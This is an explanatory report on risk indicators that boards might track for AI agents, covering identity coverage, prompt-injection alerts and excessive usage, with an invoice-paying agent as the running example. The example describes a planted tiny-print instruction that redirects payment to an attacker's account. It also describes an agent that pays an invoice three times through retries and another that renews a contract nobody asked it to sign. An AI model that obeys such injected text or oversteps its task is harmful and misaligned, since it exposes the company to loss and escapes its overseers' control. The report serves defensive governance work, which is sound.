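# Key risk indicators for AI agents at board level: identity coverage, injection alerts and excessive usage

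## What is a key risk indicator, and what must a director know about AI agents to read one?

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a number that an organisation tracks over time because a change in it signals a change in exposure to a stated risk. A bank might track staff turnover, for example, because errors and fraud may become more likely when experienced people leave. Companies now want KRIs for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools, without a person deciding each step. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), six government security agencies from five countries tell organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong with agents and to monitor the agents afterwards.

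Reports to directors and the chief information security officer (CISO) commonly include three numbers: the share of agents with a known identity and owner, the count of alerts for prompt injection (an attack through text that an agent reads), and the rate of excessive usage. No standards body appears to have defined the three as a set, and much of the advice on them comes from firms that sell agent security tools. To read them, a director needs some knowledge of how risk indicators work and of what an agent does between receiving a request and completing a task such as paying a bill.

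### Performance, control and risk

Suppose a company's AI agent checks supplier invoices against purchase orders and pays them. A performance indicator, such as the share of invoices paid by the due date, measures how well the agent does this work. A control indicator, such as the share of payments above $10,000 that a person approved beforehand, measures whether a safeguard works. A risk indicator measures the company's exposure to a particular loss. For example, a rise in the share of invoices with new bank details could signal fraud, because someone imitating a supplier needs the payment sent to a different account. That share could double even while the agent paid every invoice on time and a person approved every large payment.

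The label depends on who uses the measure, though. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010) gives the example of a trading firm that counts its unconfirmed trades. The count is a control indicator for the team that chases confirmations, a performance indicator for the dealers, whose mistakes it reflects, and a risk indicator for the staff who settle the trades, since unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail. A count of payments without a matching purchase order would work the same way at the invoice company. The manager who runs the agent would use it to track the agent's errors, the finance controllers to track failures of their matching rule, and the treasurer, who has to get the money back, to track exposure.

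By this definition, identity coverage, the share of agents with their own identity and a named owner, is initially a control indicator. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "implementation measures" for numbers that record how widely a safeguard has been adopted. It separates these from measures of whether the safeguard works, how quickly it works, and how it affects the organisation's finances and mission. Identity coverage becomes a risk indicator only when someone argues that an agent without an owner is more likely to cause a loss. That argument is reasonable, but the percentage itself is not evidence for it.

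### Leading and lagging

Indicators can be leading, changing before a loss, or lagging, changing after it. In *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, a paper for the accounting and audit consortium COSO, Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010) mostly reserve the term KRI for early signals. In their example of money that customers owe, last quarter's write-offs are a performance indicator, because those customers have already failed to pay. The latest financial results of the company's 25 largest customers are a KRI, because trouble appears there before a customer misses a payment.

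NIST uses the term more loosely. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agency that wants only authorised people in its systems and audits every login. The audit covers only past logins, so the paper suggests adding a leading indicator, such as a rise in outsiders scanning the agency's network. But it also accepts the number of severe customer disruptions in the last 90 days as a KRI, and that number counts past damage. The Institute of Operational Risk thinks truly leading indicators are rare, and warns that extending a trend line into the future does not produce one. The looser usage is probably the safer one for a director to assume, because a director who takes every KRI for an early warning will misread a count of injection alerts, which records suspicious text that has already turned up.

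Beasley and his co-authors find leading indicators by starting from a loss and working backwards. For the invoice agent, the loss might be a payment to a fraudster's account. Attempted payments to accounts missing from the supplier records came before that, and earlier still, someone may have given the agent permission to edit those records. Counting such permissions gives the earliest warning but the weakest evidence, since many unnecessary permissions never lead to a loss.

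Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also affects how soon a breach should be reported. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion report from NIST, would let a breach of a leading indicator wait for the next routine report, but calls for a message before then if a lagging indicator is breached, because the risk has already exceeded the organisation's stated tolerance.

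### Numerator and denominator

Twelve blocked payments in a month could be a lot or very little, depending on how many payments were attempted. Twelve is 3% of 400 attempts but 0.03% of 40,000. The number of blocked payments is the numerator, and the number of attempts is the denominator. The Institute of Operational Risk prefers percentages and ratios to raw counts because managers can interpret them without knowing the organisation's size.

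That advice works less well for agents than for staff turnover, because headcount changes slowly while agents' activity can multiply within a quarter. Suppose the 12 blocked payments out of 400 become 24 out of 1,600. The rate has halved, from 3% to 1.5%, but the number of blocked payments has doubled. A director who sees only the percentage will think things are improving, so the report should also show both counts.

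The denominator also needs a defined scope. Schroeder and colleagues recommend recording what each measure includes and excludes, along with its formula, target, data source and collection frequency. They also recommend that, where the organisation is large enough, someone other than the data's owner collect it. Scope is awkward to define for agents because "all our agents" can mean the known agents, which the company has found, or the estimated agents, which include those it has not found.

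### From appetite to trigger

An indicator needs a limit before anyone can act on it, and the board should set that limit. Risk appetite is how much risk the board accepts in pursuit of the company's goals. Risk tolerance is the measured limit that puts this appetite into practice. An escalation trigger is a value or event that obliges management to act or to tell the board.

At the invoice company, the chain might run as follows, with illustrative figures. The board will accept occasional payment errors in return for faster processing, but it will not accept payments to strangers. Management turns that appetite into two tolerances: staff should have to reverse no more than 0.2% of the agent's payments in a month, and completed payments to accounts outside the supplier records should stay at zero. Three triggers follow from these tolerances: at 0.15% the accounts manager investigates, at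 0.2% the matter goes to the executive risk committee, and a single completed payment to an unlisted account goes to the board at once.

Staggered triggers like these are an old practice. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of a firm that usually has between 50 and 100 open customer complaints a month. At 100 the local managers must act, at 120 their division is told too, and at 150 so is general management. The gaps give people time to fix a problem before their superiors get involved. A trigger can also go off at the first breach, or only if the next reading is also over the threshold. Waiting for another reading makes sense for a number that fluctuates a lot, such as injection alerts, but not for money that has already left the firm.

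### What the invoice agent does, step by step

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee notices odd details and asks someone. Conventional software follows fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets what it finds and adapts, at the speed of software, and it may carry on where the employee and the conventional software would stop. The comparison is useful, although OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in making their risks look manageable.

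A clerk in accounts asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, and the agent opens the first email, its attachment and the matching purchase order. The agent's language model receives both the clerk's request and the invoice as text, and either can steer what it does next. An attacker can therefore send an invoice with a line in tiny print saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment must go to a new account today. This attack, in which text that an agent reads carries instructions that redirect it, is called prompt injection. Web pages and replies from other software can carry such instructions too.

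The next step is the tool call, in which the model writes a structured request that names an action and fills in the details (pay supplier 4417, $8,200, invoice 90331). Ordinary software, not the model, then carries out the request and moves the money.

The payment system accepts the call because it arrives with a credential, a digital key or token that proves who is making it. If the agent uses the clerk's login, or shares a key with six other programs, nobody can tell from the payment log which of them acted, or shut out the agent without shutting out the rest. OpenAI recommends giving agents identities distinct from those of employees, and short-lived credentials that cover only the task in hand. Even a proper credential, which lets the agent into the payment system, does not show that this particular payment was part of the job.

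After the payment, the system returns a result, which the agent reads before choosing its next action. This loop can keep repeating uncontrollably. Suppose the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost and the agent receives an error. The agent tries twice more, so the company pays the supplier three times and also pays for the extra computing.

An agent can also go too far without repeating an action. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

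The three indicators follow from these steps:

- Identity coverage is the share of agents that have their own identity in the company's access systems and a named accountable owner.
- The injection alert count is the number of times a detector flagged content as a possible prompt injection, whether or not it was one and whether or not it had an effect.
- Excessive usage is agent activity above a set limit of volume or cost, like the repeated payments, or outside the authority of the task, like the renewal.

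### Blast radius

How much any of this matters depends on the blast radius, which is the harm an agent could still do after the enforced controls have worked. Suppose the payment system refuses any payment above $10,000, and the agent can make 200 payments an hour. A manipulated agent could still send out $2 million in an hour. If the payment system also caps the agent's total at $50,000 a day, the agent can lose no more than that in a day. Telling the agent to be careful does not reduce the maximum loss. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense", and hostile text works by competing with them.

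Agents can put data at risk as well as money. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer files and drafts replies, which a person must approve before they are sent. The approval limits what the agent can send in those replies, but the agent has still read the files, and their contents may get out another way. The invoice agent can presumably read every supplier's bank details.

None of the three indicators measures how much damage an agent could do, known as its blast radius. Two companies can both report identity coverage of 95% when the agents not covered summarise meetings at one company and pay invoices at the other.

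### Who reads the numbers

The analyst, the CISO and the executive risk committee each need different information about an injection alert on an invoice. The security operations analyst needs the sender, the text, the tool call that followed and whether money moved. The analyst may also have to stop the agent and revoke its credential, which OpenAI treats as separate jobs because a stopped agent's token can still work. The CISO sees perhaps several hundred such alerts that month and needs to know which agents attract them, which attempts got past a control and who owns the agents involved. The executive risk committee has to weigh agents against every other risk the company runs, so it needs to know whether the limits are holding and what it would cost to tighten them.

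The board needs far less information. The Institute of Operational Risk says in updated guidance that indicators can show a board whether the firm is operating within its set risk appetite, and Beasley and colleagues think directors need to follow only the indicators for the company's top risks. Our single alert would not normally reach directors unless the agent made the payment.

EY's *Enhancing cybersecurity metrics* is stricter. It says boards oversee security rather than run it, and it would move operational indicators to an appendix so that the main discussion is about business losses. Its example is a company that will not tolerate any cyber risk that could cost it more than $50 million. By that standard, all three agent indicators belong in the appendix until management can connect them to a loss the board has said it will not accept.

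## What are boards told to ask for, and how often?

Official bodies give management little help in connecting agent indicators to losses. Regulators and security agencies now tell companies to monitor their AI agents, assign each one an owner and decide in advance when to escalate a problem, but they let each company choose its own metrics. Consultants, security executives and vendors have published lists of metrics for boards. These lists overlap less than a director might expect, and none of the four compared below includes a count of prompt injection alerts.

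### What regulators and security agencies expect

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), has addressed boards most directly. It looked at how some of the country's largest banks, insurers and pension funds were using AI in late 2025, and wrote to the whole industry on 30 April 2026. It expects directors to know enough about AI to challenge management. It also expects them to oversee an AI strategy that fits the company's risk appetite, with monitoring, reporting and "clearly defined triggers" for action when a system misbehaves.

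APRA found that identity and access systems had not yet adjusted to AI agents, a problem identity coverage is meant to measure. It listed prompt injection among the common attack routes. It also found staff using AI tools outside approved controls, while many companies relied on written policy or after-the-fact checks instead of technical blocks.

APRA was also concerned that boards relied too much on vendor presentations and summaries, and didn't sufficiently examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. Boards could easily rely too much on vendors for indicators as well. Agent security products tend to come with a dashboard, and directors who see nothing else will miss any risks the vendor left out.

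APRA does not specify a metric, numerical target or reporting interval in the letter. In *APRA's AI letter*, Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Clayton Utz call the expectations testable because companies now have a published yardstick to produce evidence against. An inventory of AI tools, which APRA also wants, is easy to test because a company either has one or doesn't. "Effective monitoring" is harder to test. Companies with identity coverage of 60% and 95% could both argue that they comply, even though APRA says it may take enforcement action against companies that manage AI risk badly.

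APRA went further in August with *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), published jointly with ASIC, which regulates Australian companies and markets. It followed nine roundtables that the two regulators held with more than 380 organisations, mainly about attackers who use advanced AI, and it includes sample questions for boards. One is whether the company has already decided how it would escalate, shut down, recover and communicate in an incident, and has tested those decisions under pressure. The regulators want a company to treat it as a priority gap if directors would be debating these decisions for the first time during an incident. A company whose agent pays invoices would need to know in advance who may switch the agent off at any hour, and how suppliers will be paid while it is off. Roundtable participants spoke of "measurable resilience outcomes", but the regulators suggest no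 measures.

The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate came out within a day of APRA's letter. The agencies wrote it for people who build and run agents, so it is more technical, and it provides a basis for all three indicators. They tell operators to keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. They also recommend filters that look for prompt injection and rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and they warn that attackers can deliberately make an agent use excessive computing power.

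The agencies set no board metric or numerical target, and they give no interval more specific than "periodically". A company could still use these practices to report the number of agents missing from the registry, filter hits and tasks cut short. However, the agencies warn that agents produce long, repetitive logs from which it is hard to extract a meaningful signal, so a count taken straight from the logs may not mean much to a board.

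Their bluntest advice to organisations is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays invoices probably goes against that advice. A director could reasonably ask how many of the company's agents do, and the answer might be more useful than any of the three indicators.

### The legal duty to monitor

Company law is no more specific. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the directors' duty to monitor is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 court decision. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for overseeing major legal and compliance risks, and then to pay attention to it. A 2019 ruling about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a fatal outbreak, made it easier for shareholders' claims to survive an early motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for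 Corporate Liability*. The case became the first *Caremark* claim to reach trial, and the trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) concludes that the directors will very probably win, although their testimony raised doubts about whether the company had a proper system for reporting red flags. There appears to be no ruling yet.

A case about Boeing is more useful to a director deciding what reports to ask for. After two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's board created a safety committee, and management reported on safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of another 737 in flight, because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued, arguing that the board had ignored warnings in those reports, and listed the warnings over 95 pages of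 their complaint.

The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026. The judge took the reports as a sign that directors were doing their job, according to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were failing in their duty, and even gross negligence is not enough. A red flag must also be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that followed, the law firm Wachtell Lipton notes in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Both accounts come from firms that advise companies, and Wachtell Lipton openly welcomes the result.

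The Boeing decision seems to weaken a worry directors might have, that asking for more numbers gives future plaintiffs more to quote. The similarity requirement also suggests, though no court has said so, that a high count of injection alerts would be a poor red flag for a single fraudulent payment, and that a report that the agent had already tried to pay accounts missing from the supplier records would be a much better one.

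How far any of this applies to AI is unsettled. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk. Shareholders have started to bring AI cases elsewhere, but about training data. One sued Alphabet's directors in a federal court in California on 11 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). The shareholder's claim, which does not involve agents, is that the board ignored signs that Google was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

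The European Union puts the duty on a company's "management body". For banks, insurers and other financial firms, the main law on technology risk is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In December 2025 the German regulator BaFin issued guidance on how firms should apply DORA to AI. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding. BaFin holds management bodies ultimately accountable for technology risk and expects them to know enough to assess it, according to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*. But the guidance leaves out questions of autonomy, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*, even though autonomy separates an agent from other software.

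The NIS2 Directive covers other important sectors, such as energy, transport and health. It requires management bodies to approve cybersecurity measures, oversee their implementation and take training, and they can be held liable for failures. Like DORA, it applies to agents only as it applies to any other technology the company runs. No court or regulator appears to have ruled yet on whether a particular board oversaw its agents adequately. APRA has come closest, by naming agents in a letter about what it expects.

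### Four published lists

With so little official direction, boards may turn to published lists of metrics. *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, includes one that covers AI in general. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) lists eight minimum metrics for boards in an appendix. Koch is an independent researcher who mainly studies how agents help attackers.

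Security executives wrote the third list. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) reports that more than 30 CISOs met weekly to work out how companies can adopt agents safely. The public result, CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), names reporting topics but gives no formulas, and it advertises further templates for subscribers. The last list is from *Agentic AI and the Looming Board-Level Security Crisis* (2025) by Palo Alto Networks, a vendor that promotes its own product for securing agents on the same page.

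| List | Identity coverage | Injection alerts | Excessive usage | Closest to a harm metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | No share; wants an AI inventory and clear ownership of agents | No | No; treats daily use by staff as a sign of adoption | Significant incidents escalated to senior leaders; share fixed on time |
| Koch | Partly: number of live agents, with owners and permissions | No | No | Average time to detect and contain a compromised identity |
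| CyberRisk Alliance | As a principle: every agent needs an owner | No | No; "policy exceptions" comes nearest | Incident trends |
| Palo Alto Networks (vendor) | Partly: live register of agents and owners | No | No limit on volume or cost; every action needs an approved purpose | Incidents and near misses; harm thresholds for each use |

Boards get better advice on identity coverage than on the other two indicators. A company that followed Koch's list could calculate the share of its live agents that have an owner, although the figure would leave out any agents it had not found. Koch also wants boards to track privileged non-human identities and stale secrets, which are old keys or passwords that nobody has replaced. Palo Alto Networks wants companies to block any action they cannot tie to an authorised identity and a purpose. This is a sensible control rather than an indicator, but it is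 also close to what Palo Alto Networks sells.

Board guidance mostly presents AI usage as a good sign. PwC suggests tracking the percentage of eligible employees who use approved AI tools every day, with a rising number meaning progress. It also warns boards against relying solely on sessions, users or tokens consumed, because these can reflect experimentation "or even misuse". It notes that many AI costs rise with consumption, and wants boards to understand how management monitors them. However, it proposes no limit above which usage becomes excessive.

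Koch and APRA both treat prompt injection as a real threat, and Koch recommends testing agents against it. None of the four lists includes the number of injection alerts among the things a board needs to know. Leaving it out seems right to me as a default for directors, though a security team has good reasons to count alerts.

All four lists cover incidents or the response to them, but none includes money lost, records disclosed or completed unauthorised effects. PwC's count of significant incidents also depends on what management considers significant. Suppose the invoice agent makes nine wrong payments in a quarter, and four exceed $5,000, the threshold at which staff must tell senior leaders. If management raises the threshold to $20,000 and only one payment exceeds it, the reported count falls from four to one, though the company loses the same amount. Palo Alto Networks suggests that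 boards approve goals for each use "with thresholds for harm", which is better on this point because directors would see the threshold before the count.

One PwC metric, the percentage of AI uses that a company has sorted into risk tiers, would improve the identity coverage indicator. With tiers, a board could see coverage separately for agents that move money and agents that summarise meetings.

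None of the four sources offers evidence that boards using its metrics suffer fewer losses. The lists are professional opinion, and they differ so much that the profession does not seem to have settled on an answer. Security teams may well have all three indicators on their own dashboards, but these lists do not include injection alerts or excessive usage among the metrics directors should request.

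### What directors think of the information they get

In PwC's 2026 survey of corporate directors, only 18% rated the metrics they receive linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance as good or excellent. The figure was 25% for information about AI investments and their returns, and 31% for information about the workforce's readiness. The survey also found that 71% of directors considered AI the board capability most in need of strengthening.

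The 18% figure covers AI in general, so the figure for agents could be higher or lower. It also reflects directors' opinions, and a director can be happy with a bad metric, particularly one that is always green. PwC sells governance advice and benefits when boards feel underserved. Even so, the result is consistent with what APRA, which sells no such advice, saw when it examined large financial companies.

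Boards seem to have a similar problem with cybersecurity reports that don't cover AI. In *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, a McKinsey panel discussion with directors and CISOs, McKinsey partner Rich Isenberg said that fewer than 25% of boards look at cybersecurity metrics that relate to business impact, though he gave no source. If he is roughly right, adding three agent indicators to the usual security report would give most boards more numbers of a kind they already struggle to use.

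The panel also shows why vendor influence is hard to avoid. Manjula Talreja, whose board seats include the security companies Ping Identity and Proofpoint, said organisations could lean on vendors for support with AI risk. Vendors often know the most about how their products fail, but a board that takes this advice needs someone without a product to sell to check the figures. Otherwise it ends up relying on vendor presentations in the way APRA criticised.

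### Monthly or quarterly?

Palo Alto Networks is the only source compared here that sets an interval for both management and the board. It proposes a cross-company council that meets monthly to oversee agents and reports to the board each quarter, including on incidents and near misses. PwC asks for "regular" board reporting, continuous monitoring by management and early notice of major incidents. On the McKinsey panel, Deneen DeFiore, the CISO of United Airlines, said companies should revisit their principles for using AI weekly or even daily, and contrasted this with quarterly risk reporting. Monthly management review with quarterly board reports is therefore a reasonable convention, but it is based on one vendor's proposal and the existing schedule of board meetings.

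One argument for giving the board monthly figures is that quarterly ones arrive late. If directors meet four weeks after a quarter ends, a problem that began on its first day is about four months old when they hear of it. A company can deploy many agents in that time. Trends also take longer to confirm with quarterly figures. If a trigger requires two bad readings in a row, it can go off within two months with monthly figures but needs six with quarterly ones.

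Monthly counts of rare events vary widely by chance. Suppose a company averages three serious agent incidents a month, each independent of the others. It would see one incident or none in about 20% of months, and five or more in about 18%. A director who saw one in March and five in April would want an explanation, and management would probably offer one even though the underlying rate had not changed. Quarterly counts vary less relative to their average. The typical random swing (one standard deviation) is a third of the quarterly average of nine, compared with nearly 60% of the monthly average.

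Monthly figures also draw directors into managing security, which APRA and ASIC do not ask them to do even in a crisis. The regulators want boards to settle risk appetite and escalation authority beforehand, so that others can act quickly. A monthly report that nobody discusses may also give directors little legal protection, since Wachtell Lipton reads Delaware law as giving weight to whether boards respond to what they receive and document their response.

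A monthly report is also far too slow for a serious loss, so the argument from delay is weaker than it looks. If an attacker controlled the invoice agent unnoticed, with its cap of $50,000 a day, the company could lose $4.5 million in a 90-day quarter and $1.5 million in a 30-day month. Only an escalation trigger, such as immediate notice of any completed payment to an unlisted account, would reduce the loss to an amount a board might accept.

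Most companies are therefore better off sending a monthly report to the CISO and the executive risk committee, and a quarterly report to the board that shows each month's figures separately. Directors then get twelve sets of monthly figures a year without having to react to each one, and triggers cover anything urgent. A company that is adding agents quickly, or has just let them move money for the first time, has good reason to send the monthly figures to the chair of the board's risk committee as well, at least until the figures stabilize.

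## What does identity coverage measure, and who is missing from it?

When a company reports identity coverage of 95%, a director needs to know what test an agent had to pass to count as covered and how the company counted its agents. Changing the test or the counting method can move the figure by tens of percentage points, even if the agents stay the same.

### Five meanings of "mapped"

Security teams often call a covered agent "mapped", but they can mean very different things by it. The table uses the example of a fictional company that knows of 420 agents. Each test applies in addition to the ones above it.

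| Test | Agents that pass | Share of known agents |
|---|---|---|
| The company's register lists the agent | 420 | 100% |
| It has a named owner who still works there | 408 | 97% |
| It has its own identity and shares no key | 399 | 95% |
| Its credentials are short-lived and limited to the task | 210 | 50% |
| Each action is traceable to the person or system that started it | 126 | 30% |

A manager could truthfully present any of these percentages as the share of agents mapped. Identity coverage is 95% if it is defined as the share of agents with their own identity and a named owner. But a board that sees only "95% mapped" can't tell whether the company has given those agents identities and owners or has only entered names in a spreadsheet.

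The register test is nearly useless as a percentage, because a company that registers every agent it finds will always score 100%. The register itself is useful if the entries are good, but an entry with only a name also passes the test. OpenAI recommends recording each agent's owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

Records of who owns an agent go out of date. Borah (2026), in *Governing AI Agent Identities*, wants companies to name an owner when they create an agent, so that nobody has to work out who is accountable during an incident. Borah works for Akto, which sells agent security tools, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. Companies have a routine for closing employees' accounts when they leave, but usually have none for agents whose pilot projects have ended. Checking the owners against the payroll each month would catch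 those who have left the company, but not an owner who has moved from accounting to sales and no longer knows what the agent does.

An agent has its own identity when it does not borrow an employee's login or share a key with other software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes people handing their own credentials to agents as a common pattern and calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". Even a key that only one agent uses is weak proof of identity, because anyone who copies it can use it, and such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Presumably for this reason, the US National Security Agency's guidance asks for each agent to have a cryptographic identity with unique keys or certificates, according to a vendor's summary, *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*.

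The test for short-lived, limited credentials is much harder to pass. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, a clerk's request to an invoice agent would create a task token, which records who asked, which running program will do the work, and what the work may include. The agent's software would then exchange this token for a narrower credential that works on one system for a short time, so a stolen credential would soon stop working.

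Borah suggests that a credential should expire sooner than the company would take to notice its misuse. A key that lasts a year does not meet that standard at a company that needs three days to detect a theft. Scope also matters, because a credential that opens the whole customer database can allow a lot of damage even if it lasts only ten minutes. Borah also warns against counting a key as limited just because someone has moved it into a secrets manager (a secure store for passwords and keys). The key is safer there, but it still opens the same systems.

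Finally, OpenAI wants work to be traceable, with records that connect the person or system that started it to the running agent, the task, the action and its effect. That connection is easily lost when one agent passes work to another, and NIST points to efforts to develop tokens that carry the original authority along the whole chain. A logged approval does not settle accountability either. NIST warns that agents that ask for approval too often train people to click "allow" without reading, so the log may contain the name of someone who made no real decision.

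Tracing every action also means keeping a record of what employees asked for. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents implies for the people they act for. OpenAI's partial answer is to keep identifiers and decisions while recording as little prompt content as possible. A company might therefore have a decent reason not to trace everything its note-taking agents do, but it's harder to think of one for agents that make payments.

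### Why no standard settles the matter

A yes-or-no test is awkward because an agent's identity has several parts that can change separately. OpenAI lists a bill of materials (a record of the software the agent consists of), the identity of the running program, the task, and often identifiers for the client software and the session. If a developer gives the invoice agent a new language model and a new tool, the agent still counts as mapped because it keeps its account and owner, but the register's description of it is out of date.

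NIST is working on this, but it has not produced a definition that a board could adopt. In the February 2026 paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public which details are essential to an agent's identity, whether that identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. A company has to answer roughly these questions before it can calculate coverage.

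The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since started a series of posts on the subject, the second of which is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which are relevant to the short-lived credentials in the table. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".) The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products, which would help engineers but wouldn't necessarily give directors a formula.

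There is more agreement about what identity agents should have. In replies to a separate NIST request for information, Okta, Cloudflare, the OpenID Foundation and others favoured unique, verifiable credentials for each agent, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). It also reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these organisations sell identity or security products, so their support for agent credentials is unsurprising. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the federal government has no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

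Until a standard exists, a company has to choose its own test, state it beside the percentage and keep it the same from month to month. If it tightens the test, it should recalculate the earlier figures or start a new line on the chart. Otherwise, a drop from 95% to 50% caused by the stricter test will look like a serious decline in security.

### How companies find their agents

The calculation also requires the number of agents. No single system lists them all, so companies combine information from several sources. The most common are the identity provider (the system that handles logins and issues access tokens), network and API gateways (checkpoints for requests between programs), vendors of software the company already uses, and employees' laptops.

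| Where the company looks | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider logs | Agents with their own account, or with an approved connection to company software | Agents that use an employee's login; keys that a software service issued directly |
| Network and API gateways | Programs that call AI models or business systems through the checkpoint | Traffic from home networks; agents inside a vendor's cloud; several agents behind one shared key |
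| Software vendors | Agents that staff built or switched on inside purchased products | Products that staff bought without telling IT; features that the vendor doesn't label as agents |
| Laptops and servers | Locally installed agents and the keys in their configuration files | Personal devices; agents that run in somebody else's cloud |

Agents on laptops are particularly easy to miss. NIST notes that many developers prefer to run agents on their own machines, often under their own user accounts, which makes it hard to keep a central register of agent identities. The identity provider's logs attribute such an agent's activity to the employee. A scan of the laptop may find the agent if the company manages the laptop and the scanner recognises the program.

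Agents that a vendor runs can be hard to count even when the company knows it bought the product. OpenAI acknowledges that customers may not be able to see parts of the infrastructure, and advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply. A contract that requires the vendor to provide an exportable list of active agents and their creators would make counting much easier. Without such a list, someone has to log in to each product and check.

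The methods also provide different information about the agents they find. According to OpenAI, gateway records can show which action an agent attempted and under what authority, while device records help establish the agent's state at the time. Records from the harness, the software that connects the language model to its tools, can often show the purpose and which credentials the agent used. A company may therefore need two or three methods to fill in one register entry, even for an agent it has already found.

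The company must also decide what counts as one agent. Suppose the invoice agent starts 580 short-lived copies of itself to clear the month-end backlog, and each copy inherits its identity and owner. Counting copies would raise the company's total from 420 to 1,000 and its coverage from 95% to 98%, even though the same 21 agents still failed the test. The company can avoid this by counting deployments, meaning each agent that someone set up for a purpose. It would then need a rule for copies that receive different tools or permissions, which should probably count separately.

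### Estimating the agents nobody has found

A company can estimate how many unknown agents it has by comparing two searches, a method known as capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the fictional company's 420 agents came from two searches. Method A, which uses the identity provider's logs, finds 300 agents. Method B, which uses gateway traffic, finds 240. Both lists include 120 of the same agents, so the company knows of 300 + 240 − 120 = 420 agents.

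Method B found 120 of the 300 agents on A's list, or 40%. If B is just as likely to find an agent that A missed as one that A found, then B must have found about 40% of all the company's agents. B found 240, and 240 is 40% of 600. As a formula:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 300 × 240 ÷ 120 = 600

So both searches missed about 180 agents. The company has mapped 399 agents, which is 95% of the 420 known agents but only 66.5% of the estimated 600. Coverage on the strictest test, traceability, is 30% of known agents and 21% of the estimated total.

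Even if the assumption behind the estimate is correct, its 95% interval is roughly 540 to 660 agents, because chance affects which agents each search finds. Coverage would then be between about 60% and 74%, so reporting it as 66.5% overstates the method's precision.

A bigger worry is the assumption that the two searches are independent, meaning that finding an agent with one method doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. Real searches tend to violate this because some agents are easy to find by any method. An agent that the IT department set up will have its own account and send its traffic through the gateway, while one that an analyst set up informally may do neither.

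Suppose the company has 600 agents, 300 set up by IT and 300 set up informally. Method A finds 80% of the IT agents and 20% of the informal ones, again 300 in total. Method B finds 64% and 16%, again 240. Because both methods now find mostly IT agents, the overlap rises from 120 to about 163. The formula then gives 300 × 240 ÷ 163, or about 440 agents instead of the true 600, because the larger overlap makes the searches look more thorough than they were.

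Agents that neither method can find are worse still, because they don't affect the calculation at all. If there were another 200 agents running on laptops, using employees' logins and connecting from home, the searches would still return 300, 240 and 120, and the estimate would still be 600. True coverage would be 399 out of 800, or about 50%.

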